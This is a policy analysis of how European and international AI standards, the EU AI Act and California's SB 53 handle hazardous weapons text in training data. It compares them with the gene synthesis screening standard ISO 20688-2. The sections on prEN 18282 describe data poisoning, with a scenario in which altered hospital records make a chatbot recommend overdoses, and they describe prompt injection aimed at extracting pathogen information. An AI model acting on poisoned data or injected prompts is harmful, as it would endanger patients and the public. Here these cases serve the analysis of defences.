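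Anyone who wants a hazard clause in prEN 18284 should ideally propose it before the enquiry. Law firm CMS lists datasets and bias among the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when such a draft skips the final vote, the committee handles comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the enquiry succeeded, a biosecurity expert's comments would therefore not change the first edition. If the draft failed, as EN 18286 did, the committee would have to work through the comments, including the expert's, before another vote.

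### Poisoned data in prEN 18284 and prEN 18282

In Davenport's outline, only clauses 7.10 and 8.11 treat the content of data as a threat. Both deal with data poisoning and refer the reader to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

CEN/CENELEC published the enquiry draft of prEN 18282 in May 2026 and plans to publish the final standard in January 2027. In Lithuania the enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July. The Commission had found an earlier working draft too weak to support a presumption of conformity, and ETUC reported that the drafters were undertaking "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". The Commission's review before the enquiry can evidently lead a committee to redraft a standard extensively.

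The draft sets out a sequence of steps for a provider. An attacker with access to one of Cedar's hospitals could alter a few hundred records so that the chatbot recommends an overdose whenever a patient's notes mention a certain drug.

1. Cedar describes the relevant circumstances, including its assets and how the system operates (clause 6). One such circumstance is that many hospital staff can edit the records.
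2. It identifies vulnerabilities and threats (clauses 7 and 8), such as records that arrive with no proof that they are unaltered.
3. It decides which risks are relevant (clause 9).
4. It selects measures (clause 10). For data poisoning, the draft groups them under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.
5. It tests the system, including its resistance to poisoning, against acceptance criteria (clause 11), and documents the results (clause 12).

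The scope statement promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves that judgment to the developer. Because some techniques are immature, the draft also lets a provider use an alternative to one it cannot reasonably attain, provided it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

### ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090

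The other two security documents treat training data in much the same way. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a 16-page standard that national standards bodies have already approved. Its 13 principles cover five stages of a system's life, according to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning, hidden instructions in the material a model reads, and weaknesses in data pipelines among the risks the standard addresses.

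Its title covers models as well as systems, so Birch, which sells a model but no high-risk system, could apply it directly to the pretraining corpus. prEN 18282, by contrast, is written for high-risk systems and only mentions that others may use it. But the standard still aims to protect the security of the AI, so Birch would vet its corpus for tampering.

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when prEN 18282 borrowed its definitions of data poisoning and model theft. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it will probably influence European providers mainly through prEN 18282, which sets requirements and uses the same definition of poisoning.

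### Why a poisoning check misses weapons text

Under that definition, poisoning requires an attacker who manipulates data. Birch's corpus might contain a chemistry thesis with a working route to a nerve agent. The student who wrote it was not attacking a language model, and the file came from the university's own website and has not changed since. A model trained on it will behave as its developer expects, but will also learn more about nerve agents. Provenance records, tamper checks and searches for hidden triggers could all catch the altered hospital records in Cedar's case, but none would flag the thesis.

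The two kinds of check protect different people. If Cedar misses the poisoned records, its own patients may get the wrong dose. If Birch keeps the thesis, its model still works well for its customers, but the victims could be people who have never used it.

Poisoning and hazardous data overlap in some cases. An attacker might post real weapons instructions across thousands of web pages so that future models learn them, which would count as poisoning because the attacker manipulated the data to change the model's behaviour. But a developer would have trouble telling the attacker's pages from ordinary copies of the same text, and would have just as much reason to remove the copies.

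Each draft's division of labour is sensible on its own, but together they leave out harmful data that nobody has tampered with. prEN 18284 addresses harmful content only as poisoning, which it leaves to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 does not replace requirements on data governance, which are the subject of prEN 18284.

A provider could still try to bring filtering under prEN 18282 by treating it as a control against direct prompt injection. The draft defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which someone gives the system crafted input to make it act against its intended use. A user who tricks Cedar's chatbot into explaining how to spread a pathogen fits this well. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit or contain the consequences of an attack, and a model that never learned the subject has much less to reveal. Cedar could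 therefore list filtering as a control, but it could equally list better refusal training.

The other way is through the term "exposure-restricted data", which the draft defines as data that pose an unacceptable risk "when exposed to unauthorized parties". Weapons instructions seem to fit this definition. Models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text, so the safest way to protect such data would be to keep them out of the corpus. The term is probably meant for patient records and trade secrets, though, and the argument is weak for anything already on the open web. Birch could fairly object that the university already lets anyone download the thesis. The argument would be stronger for a laboratory's unpublished protocols.

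### What a hazard clause might look like

The drafters already have a pattern for handling a difficult subject. They put a short clause in the dataset standard and refer to a second standard for the detail, as they did for bias and poisoning. A clause 7.12 on hazardous data could require the provider to do three things:

- screen raw data against the criteria in a companion standard;
- record the share it removed and an estimate of the share that remains;
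- justify keeping any data that meet the criteria.

The last item would leave room for Glarou and Jaggi's method, which needs hazardous documents during training.

The companion standard could borrow the five headings in prEN 18282:

- **Prevent.** The developer leaves out sources that consist mostly of hazardous material, so it never has to store them.
- **Detect.** It screens every remaining document and measures the filter's recall with planted ones.
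- **Respond.** It holds back any batch in which the filter performs badly until a specialist has reviewed it.
- **Resolve.** If it discovers after training that the filter missed a large group of documents, it retrains the model or applies a later safeguard, then tests the result.
- **Control.** If it cannot remove the knowledge, it limits who can use the model and does not release the weights.

The "resolve" rule would be the hardest to write, because a developer can easily delete a file from a corpus but not what a trained model has learned from it. Retraining a large model from scratch could be so expensive that a rule always requiring it would tempt developers not to look for missed documents. A milder rule might require retraining only when tests show that the model's hazardous knowledge has risen above a stated level. Poisoning raises the same difficulty, so prEN 18282's drafters have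 already had to consider it.

The annotation clause would need a counterpart too. Some of the most useful training data for a chatbot are questions answered by experts, and a chemist trying to be helpful could write a dangerous answer. It would also have to cover the labelled examples used to train a hazard classifier, because the hazardous ones need secure storage for as long as the developer keeps the classifier.

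The companion standard would also have to contain definitions, examples and measures for hazardous data, as prEN 18283 does for bias. Without that standard, clause 7.12 would refer to criteria that don't exist, and each provider would go back to writing its own.

### Would the obstacles to Article 10(5) apply?

The committee has decided to leave Article 10(5) out of the standard, and its reasons are a fair test of whether hazard filtering could be included. Article 10(5) allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Davenport said the committee omitted it partly because it is a conditional permission, not a requirement. The other reason was that the committee lacked both prior art and specific knowledge. He asked, for instance, how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

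The vague wording is an obstacle, but it seems less serious for hazardous data than for sensitive data. To show that sensitive data are strictly necessary, a provider has to rule out every alternative, including synthetic and anonymised data, and the answer will differ from case to case. Deciding what is hazardous also takes judgement, but specialists can settle much of it in advance with a list of subjects and labelled examples. Vagueness alone has not stopped the committee, which is also writing metrics for phrases such as "sufficiently representative" that are hardly clearer.

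When Davenport spoke in June 2025, there was probably as little prior art for filtering as for paragraph 5. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment both appeared later that year. The committee could now draw on published pipelines, error rates and tests, at least for biology. But these are research results, and they conflict on how well a filtered model resists fine-tuning. A standard could reasonably specify how to test a filter now, but prescribing one design would be premature.

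The committee's own knowledge is easier to improve. According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of its delay. Davenport asked for more people, particularly on dataset governance, and said national standards bodies can nominate them. The working group could gain a biosecurity specialist within months if a government or research institute paid for the specialist's time.

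His other reason is the most serious. Paragraph 5 is at least in the Act, but Article 10 doesn't mention hazard filtering, even as a permission. Clause 7.12 would therefore have no obvious entry in the annex that matches the standard to the law. The drafters could match it to item (h), on shortcomings that prevent compliance, but the Commission might reject that when assessing the draft. Better wording or more experts would not solve this, because only the EU's legislators can add a duty to the Act.

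JTC 21 can write a voluntary standard before the law calls for one. It has published one on the competence of AI ethicists, EN 18274, and it took up ISO/IEC 42001 for European adoption without intending to harmonise it. According to Luxembourg's data sheet, the committee's remit is to meet market and societal needs as well as to support EU legislation. JTC 21 could therefore start a separate standard on hazardous data, which developers could cite in the data quality requirements they write under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard would bring no presumption of conformity, but the criteria for clause 7.12 would already exist if the law later called for them.

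## Standards for general-purpose AI models: the missing European request and proposals to fill the gap

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, decide what to filter when they pretrain their general-purpose models, often long before anyone builds a high-risk system with them. The European standards described so far apply mainly to the companies that build those systems. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for model developers, but by December 2026 the European Commission had not publicly requested one.

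### What the AI Act says about model standards

Article 40 of the Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models. A developer that followed a harmonised standard for these models would be presumed to meet whichever duties in Articles 53 and 55 the standard covered. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models in general. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

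Several of these duties concern training data or what a model learns from it:

| Provision | Duty | What a standard could add on filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Keep technical documentation, including how the developer curated its data ("cleaning, filtering, etc.") | A fixed format for reporting what the filter looked for, removed and missed |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the content used for training | Little, since removed documents are not content used for training |
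| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model using standardised protocols | A common test of hazardous knowledge |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, including those that arise in development | Filtering as a required or recommended measure |

Under Annex XI, some developers must already describe their filtering, but Birch could comply by writing that it removed duplicates and spam. Most developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk, even though filtering matters most when anyone can download the weights.

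Article 55(1)(b) is the best legal basis for a filtering clause. The Act's preamble gives lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example of systemic risk, and hazardous text in a training corpus is plausibly one source of that risk. A standard for general-purpose models would therefore avoid the main difficulty with prEN 18284, which is that Article 10 provides almost no basis for a hazard clause.

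### The code of practice as a stand-in

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), developers can show compliance by following a harmonised standard once one exists, relying on an approved code of practice until then, or satisfying the Commission by other adequate means.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills the gap for now. It took eleven months to develop, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, whereas a standard can take years. Its safety chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example mitigation, but signatories may choose others.

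A standard would have more legal weight than a code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the two as similar practical tools but adds that standards carry a presumption of conformity. But both articles let developers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", so a standard that left out filtering might displace a code that at least mentions it.

In the meantime, the Commission can enforce the duties without a standard. Its powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The AI Office can also follow up by evaluating a model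 itself, so it could ask Birch how it treats weapons text and test the answer, but it has no agreed measure of whether a filter is good enough.

### Why the Commission has not asked

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the Commission was delaying the model standards so it could test the code of practice first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise says that the timing of a standards request depends largely on how well the code works.

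The Commission's existing requests cover only the rules for high-risk systems, so they do not fill the gap. JTC 21 has not visibly started work on general-purpose models by itself either. None of the major projects that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 has such models in its title.

Article 40 directs the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", but it puts the words "as applicable" before the duties of model developers, which gives the Commission an argument for waiting (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The same paragraph names one subject for general-purpose models, energy-efficient development, and does not mention dangerous knowledge.

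The Commission has reason to wait before requesting standards, because filtering research is moving quickly and developers' experience with the code should show which duties need more detail. But it made its first request for high-risk standards in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, so it has been willing to start from an unsettled text. Experts could begin work on definitions and test methods now, as these are likely to change less than the filters.

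Without a request, the Commission also seems unable to use the Act's fallback. Article 41 lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request or fail to deliver an adequate standard, but only after it has requested one.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider reforms that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The reforms would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Hazardous-data filtering is a good candidate for both changes, since a body with biosecurity expertise could write the specification and the Commission could then draw on it. Parliament and the Council must still examine the proposal.

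### What a request could ask for

The request is the Commission's best opportunity to get filtering into a standard, because the Commission has little say over the technical content later. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in *Standard Setting* that a request specifies which parts of a law the standards must cover and when the standards bodies should deliver them. The Commission consults those bodies and other interested parties on a draft, which representatives of EU governments must approve. A government that wanted a filtering standard could therefore press for one at this stage.

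The wording would probably be indirect. In its amended request for high-risk systems, the European Commission described the standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", and a clause that required a blocklist followed by a classifier would be neither. The Commission's checklist for assessing finished standards is another reason to expect indirect wording. According to the Commission, it covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether its requirements concern the product instead of the company's competence or resources. A requirement to employ a biosecurity specialist would do badly on the last criterion. A limit of 0.01% on hazardous documents in the corpus would do better there, but worse on reproducibility unless the standard also specified how to estimate the share.

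A performance requirement could instead limit what the trained model can do, for example by setting a maximum score on a test of hazardous biology. Birch could meet that limit without filtering anything, by training its model to refuse the questions. If the standard also required models with public weights to stay below the maximum after a set amount of fine-tuning on hazardous text, a model that relied on refusal training would probably fail. A filtered model might pass, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning.

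Such a clause would push developers of open-weight models towards filtering without naming it, and would allow a better method if someone found one. The amount of fine-tuning to use in the test would be contentious because experimental results vary widely on how long the protection lasts. Testers would also need a store of hazardous text to carry out the attack.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the high-risk standards will be able to set numerical limits. They argue that food safety experts can say how many parts per million of lead are acceptable, but that AI is too diverse and too new for such limits. The objection that AI is too diverse is weaker for filtering, which concerns one kind of product and a few kinds of dangerous knowledge. The objection that it is too new still applies. Toxicologists know roughly how much lead harms a child, but nobody has comparable evidence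 on how many documents about nerve agents, or what test score, would make an attack more likely.

Drafters may also leave the subject out of the standard. According to Pouget and colleagues, working groups sometimes resolve objections by omitting controversial material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested.

### The pause on new European work

JTC 21 can in principle write a standard on its own initiative, but on 30 September 2025 the technical boards of its parent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, postponed the registration of any new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request M/593 and its amendment. According to ETUC, the boards acknowledged that some of these proposals respond to market needs. Some JTC 21 experts expressed concerns about this decision and the measures that followed in October.

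The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry. In practice, according to ETUC, the responsible working group must finish dealing with the enquiry comments before starting on a new proposal. A standard on hazardous training data would most naturally go to working group 3, which had not finished the dataset and bias standards by July 2026. The pause therefore very probably still applied to that group in December.

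The pause is reasonable for a committee that is short of experts and late with its main task. But it means that the people best placed to write a filtering standard cannot formally start until they have finished a dataset standard that does not cover filtering. Read literally, the decision would also pause work under a new request for model standards, since that work would not be part of M/593, though the boards could presumably make an exception.

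Some related work continues. According to ETUC, working group 2 planned to base the committee's catalogue of AI risks on contributions it had set aside to finish the risk management standard sooner. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a project called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management", which is probably the same work. The project is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements.

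### A catalogue written for standards drafters

The fullest proposal aimed at standards for these models is *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024), by Gipiškis, San Joaquin, Chin and colleagues. It lists many ways in which general-purpose AI can cause harm, and measures against them. The list runs from model development and training to deployment, and includes both established and experimental methods. Koen Holtman, one of the co-authors, also helped write *Standard Setting*.

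The catalogue's entry on training data treats the difficulty of filtering large web scrapes as a source of risk. Large-scale scraping makes it easier for poisoned, inaccurate or toxic data to enter the corpus, and removing them is either very hard or means losing a lot of useful data. The entry is mainly about data that make a model malfunction or behave offensively. An accurate, well-written weapons manual does neither, so a drafter who relied on this entry alone could reproduce the gap in the European drafts.

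Gipiškis and colleagues wrote before *Deep Ignorance* showed that an inexpensive classifier can keep much of the text a blocklist would remove, so their pessimism about losing useful data now looks somewhat overstated. Filtering still removes useful data, but a standard could now call for developers to measure the trade-off.

The catalogue describes measures instead of prescribing them, and stays neutral between regulatory systems. This makes it useful in many countries, but it leaves the hardest drafting to the committee. The steps from a description to something an auditor could enforce might look like this:

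1. Description: "Developers can screen pretraining data for content that would help someone build a weapon."
2. Recommendation: "The developer should screen pretraining data for content that would help someone build a weapon."
3. Requirement: "The developer shall remove documents that meet the criteria in Annex A, and shall estimate the residual rate by the method in Annex B."

The second step requires one word, but the third requires two annexes, which would contain nearly all the technical work: the definition of hazardous content, the labelled examples, the sampling plan and the planted documents.

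Gipiškis and colleagues put their catalogue in the public domain so that standards experts could copy it. Experts who contribute text to a European standard assign the rights to exploit it to CEN and CENELEC. Because the catalogue is in the public domain, drafters can copy its wording into a standard without permission, and others can still use the same wording afterwards.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it they have used. ETUC does not say whether the contributions behind the new risk catalogue include this one, and under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. An outsider will probably have to wait for the published check list and compare it with the contribution.

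### International work on generative AI

The European pause does not bind ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI. It had 48 standards under development in July 2026, several of them on generative AI. None of the projects listed by ETUC and Portail Qualité mentions harmful training content in its title, but four cover fairly closely related subjects.

| Project | Subject | Possible use for filtering |
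|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems | Could recommend filtering as a measure |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Guidance on the quality of generative AI output | Could treat dangerous answers as a defect |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Could supply methods for testing what a filtered model still knows |
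| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality assessment of systems that turn text prompts into text | Could supply a common test format |

TS 25568 is the best fit. It was under development in July 2026, so national members may still be able to propose text on training data. But it is titled as guidance, so it will probably contain recommendations instead of requirements.

ISO/IEC 25590 belongs to the working group on data but covers a model's output rather than its training data. If its drafters follow ISO/IEC 5259, a correct synthesis route could again count as good data.

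The committee has also been amending its basic standards, ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology and ISO/IEC 23053 on machine learning systems, to cover generative AI. National members approved both amendments with comments, according to ETUC, and further amendments on AI agents are due. A later amendment could define hazardous-data filtering. This small step would give every other standard the same term, and developers could no longer use "filtering for harmful content" to describe whatever they chose to remove.

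International guidance would not easily become a European harmonised standard. The European Commission ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001 to support Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for. A filtering standard from SC 42 might be easier to adopt if it covered measurable properties of a corpus or model. Otherwise, JTC 21 would have to rewrite it.

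### California's rule on standards

An international standard could have some legal effect in California without official citation. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

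Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The framework must also describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name or require any particular standard. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to one million dollars per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

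If Birch is large enough for the law to apply, it could truthfully write that its risk management follows ISO/IEC 42001 without revealing anything about its training data. No published AI standard specifically calls for the removal of weapons text, so Birch would not have to justify departing from one. It would also have to describe its mitigations, but it could list only refusal training and monitoring.

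If TS 25568 recommended filtering, Birch could truthfully cite the document without following the recommendation, or leave the document out. Either way, a journalist or customer could compare its framework with Alder's and ask why only one of them filters. A recommendation would therefore have some value under SB 53, even though it has almost none in a certification audit.

A mandatory filtering clause would do more, because if Birch claimed to conform to the standard and did not filter, it could be making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. That prohibition would apply only if Birch had claimed to conform.

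Developers would not have to wait for ISO, because the law also refers to industry-consensus best practices. Several large companies could agree on a short document that defines hazardous subjects and explains how to report a filter's recall and residual rate. This would be much faster than developing a formal standard, though the companies would be setting the standard for their own conduct. They would also have to disclose much more about their filtering than they have so far.

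Two features of the law limit how far it could support filtering. First, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Birch could argue that this exception covers information in a thesis on a university website. Alder could reply that the danger comes from a model that combines scattered papers and corrects a user's mistakes, which no single web page does. Second, the threshold of 10^26 operations excludes smaller open-weight models, including any the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

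## ISO 20688-2: a quality standard for synthetic DNA that includes hazard screening

ISO 20688-2, published in March 2024, covers the production and quality control of DNA made to order (ISO, 2024). Most of it concerns properties such as purity and yield, but it also calls on manufacturers to check orders for parts of pathogens and toxins. No published AI standard calls for removing weapons text from training data.

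### How a hazard check got into a quality standard

A laboratory can order a gene by sending its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a manufacturer that builds and ships the molecule. Vaccine developers use this service, but it also lets people obtain parts of a pathogen without handling the organism. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, recalls that a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address in 2006.

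Five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and wrote a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (HHS, 2010) recommended that manufacturers check the customer and the sequence, and follow up where necessary. The ISO standard has much the same steps, so its drafters had existing practice to draw on, which JTC 21's working group lacked for Article 10(5).

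ISO's biotechnology committee wrote the standard, with the German standards body DIN as secretariat, and the final vote closed in February 2024. BGI, a Chinese genomics company, reports that its research arm and China's National Institute of Metrology co-developed it. The foreword credits only the committee, so the text doesn't show which members wanted the screening clause. Manufacturers that already screened had a commercial reason to want the clause, because their competitors could save money by not screening.

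The introduction to ISO 20688-2 names biosecurity first in a list of "quality indicators" that also includes purity, yield and size. A toxin gene made without errors would do very well on the other indicators, just as a correct nerve agent recipe scores well under ISO/IEC 5259. The drafters added biosecurity to the list and gave it a clause, without trying to derive hazard from the meaning of quality. A hazard characteristic could be added to ISO/IEC 5259 in the same way.

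Screening also fits easily into a manufacturer's routine, because Clause 4.1 requires a documented process for receiving orders and manufacturers already check whether they can make each sequence. Likewise, AI developers already run their corpora through software that removes duplicates and spam, so a hazard filter would add a step to an existing process.

### Which parts are mandatory

| Provision | Status |
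|---|---|
| Document a process for assessing biosecurity risk (4.1) | Shall |
| Evaluate whether an ordered gene fragment can be made correctly (7.2.2) | Shall |
| Screen ordered sequences for pathogens and toxins (4.4, 6.2) | Should |
| Have a procedure to ensure that customers for dangerous sequences are legitimate (4.4) | Should |
| After a match, either investigate further or reject the order (6.2) | Shall |
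| Refuse or report an order that still raises concerns (6.2) | May |
| Follow legitimate-use guidelines when making pathogen or toxin DNA (6.2) | Shall |
| Obtain a written description of the intended use of DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin (6.2) | Shall |
| Verify that this use fits the customer's activities (6.2) | Shall, "whenever possible" |
| Keep records of such orders for at least eight years (6.2) | Recommended |

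ISO 20688-2 requires a manufacturer to check whether it can make a sequence, but only recommends screening the sequence for hazards. Most of the binding duties apply only after screening finds a match, so a manufacturer that never screens avoids them.

One duty partly closes this gap, because screening is the only reliable way to meet it. A manufacturer must obtain a written description of use whenever a customer orders DNA from a regulated pathogen or toxin, even if nobody noticed what the sequence was. If a university laboratory ordered the gene for lethal factor, part of the anthrax toxin, a manufacturer that screens would probably get a match, ask what the gene is for, compare the answer with the laboratory's publications and record the result. A manufacturer that doesn't screen would ship the gene and unknowingly breach the standard. Berman makes a similar argument about export controls,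 which do not mention screening but are very hard to obey without it.

A clause on training data could use this approach by requiring a developer to record a justification for every weapons document it kept. Birch could not then comply by skipping the search for such documents, but an auditor would still need a way to find any that Birch had missed.

Several writers have mistaken the standard's recommendation to screen sequences for a requirement. Berman writes that sequences "must be screened" under the standard, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) describes it as setting basic requirements for a screening mechanism. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) more accurately lists it among the documents that recommend screening. A "should" in an ISO standard evidently has some influence outside an audit, because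 people cite it as the norm.

ISO may add a third part to the standard, devoted to screening, and registered a proposal for it in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). The new part would also cover RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines with which a laboratory makes its own DNA), neither of which Part 2 covers. The proposed title includes "screening requirements", while the scope statement describes "implementation guidance" but ends by stating that the standard requires screening. The project is at the earliest stage, so its drafters can still decide whether to set requirements or give guidance.

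### Whose list defines a dangerous sequence

The standard recommends screening against "a list of pathogens and toxins" and suggests an internationally recognised database, but its main text does not list any dangerous sequences. An informative annex gives an example of how to rank risks. According to Berman, the annex refers to the control list of the Australia Group (42 states that coordinate their export controls on biological and chemical weapons materials) and to part of the US list of dangerous agents.

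Official lists suit a public standard because they are mostly names. Naming the smallpox virus doesn't help anyone make it, and the standard doesn't need to explain which parts of the genome make it deadly. Governments can also add an agent to their lists without revising the ISO standard, which would take a committee and a vote. UK guidance from 2024 defines sequences of concern by their match to "current and future iterations" of the UK's regulated agents, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). Adding an agent to the UK list therefore changes what British manufacturers should look for without any change to the guidance.

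ISO's reference is much looser. A standard can make an outside document binding by naming it as a normative reference, but ISO 20688-2 names none, so two manufacturers could use different lists and both follow the standard. It defines a "sequence of concern" as one of at least 50 base pairs (paired letters of DNA) that either encodes "biological functions" or directly confers or enhances toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Read literally, the first half of that definition covers almost any gene, so it doesn't settle which sequences to screen for either.

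Lists of organisms are also a poor guide to individual genes. Most genes in the anthrax bacterium have little or nothing to do with what makes it dangerous. Beal and Alexanian give examples of the resulting difficulties:

- Some sequences unique to a regulated pathogen have become common, harmless tools in laboratories.
- Some strains of *E. coli*, which is not regulated, carry a toxin very similar to the regulated cholera toxin.
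- Some genes are unique to a dangerous organism, but nobody has shown that they contribute to disease.

The remedy would be a list of genes and what they do. A US advisory board asked the government in 2006 to clarify which genetic elements its export controls covered. By the end of 2025, Beal and Alexanian knew of no effort by US, UK or EU authorities to build such a database. A detailed list would also be more sensitive than a list of names, because it would show which parts of a pathogen matter most. According to Berman, some researchers have proposed keeping one in a secure repository. This would resemble the restricted annexes that some other standards use.

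### Match length, missed orders and audits

The standard recommends screening sequences longer than 50 base pairs, or following regional guidelines. The length matters because a customer can order a gene in short pieces and join them afterwards. The 2010 US guidance recommended comparing stretches of 200 letters with the official lists, and its 2023 revision recommended moving to 50 by 2026. Comparing shorter stretches catches more hazardous sequences, but it also flags more harmless sequences that match by chance.

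The standard does not specify how close a match must be or which program should find it. It also sets no limit on how many dangerous orders a manufacturer may miss, which would be the counterpart of a limit on the residual rate in a filtered corpus. A manufacturer with a very poor screening program could therefore follow every recommendation in clause 6.2.

A match doesn't have to lead to refusal if there is evidence of legitimate use, such as past publications, a research programme or affiliation with an institution. Guidance has since become more specific about how to check this evidence. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found that international and national guidance from 2024 and 2025 agrees on checking every customer's identity and, for sequences of concern, the customer's legitimacy and intended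 use.

Auditing is the weakest part of this approach. Contracts can cite ISO 20688-2 and certifiers can use it, but Beal and Alexanian write that the field has no agreed way to verify whether a manufacturer screens effectively. According to EBRC, as of 2022 a company had to demonstrate its screening to join the IGSC but faced no further test after that. Berman adds that test orders have shown some members do not screen consistently.

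By October 2025 two organisations, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), had opened independent testing websites where a manufacturer can run its screening software on unlabelled sequences and receive a pass or fail. EBRC, a US-based engineering biology consortium, was placing realistic orders with companies to test the whole process, including the checks on customers. Beal and Alexanian suggest that certifiers could draw on this experience to audit companies against ISO 20688-2. These audits would need such tests as well as the standard, because the standard only recommends screening.

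An AI auditor could use the same two methods, with planted documents in place of the test orders. The DNA field took about 16 years after its first industry protocol to reach this point, even though its test material is easier to handle than an AI auditor's would be.

### Whether governments rely on the standard

The US and UK governments rely mainly on their own guidance. NIST lists ISO 20688-2 on its *Standards, Guides and Protocols* page but notes that the listing is for information and does not imply endorsement. Berman expects the standard to be most useful to countries that lack the resources to write their own rules. Berman adds that governments often adopt ISO standards by reference in their laws, but this one is voluntary. Uptake of the international standards and guidance varies, according to Peresson's *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (2025), a set of IBBIS slides.

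A 2024 White House framework restricted federally funded researchers to buying synthetic DNA from manufacturers that comply with its screening rules, starting in April 2025. Berman cites an estimate that these researchers make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. However, manufacturers vouch for their own compliance, and only 19 organisations were on a public list of those that had done so by July 2025. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised framework with verifiable screening within months. A year later, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* reported that the government had still not issued it.

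The UK's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. As of April 2026, Berman knew of no country that had made screening mandatory, although the European Commission had proposed it in a Biotech Act and members of the US Congress had introduced a bill. California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have made the IGSC's practice, rather than ISO's, the minimum.

### How well screening works

The largest published comparison of screening programs measures whether they agree, not whether they catch dangerous orders. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four independently developed programs. The sequences came from regulated pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA.

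The team counted the programs as agreeing that a sequence was dangerous if at least one flagged it and none cleared it, and as agreeing that it was harmless if at least two cleared it and none flagged it. By that fairly generous measure, the programs agreed on 80.5% of all sequences but on only 52.8% of those from regulated pathogens and toxins. They contradicted each other on 8.5% of the sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, and the remaining 39% or so were mostly genes that scientists understand too poorly to judge.

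The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of manufacturers, software developers, policymakers and scientists, then wrote rules for deciding the contested cases. Anyone proposing a change must support it with scientific literature, and members vote after a week's notice. The first version cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for regulated viruses, but by only 10.7% overall.

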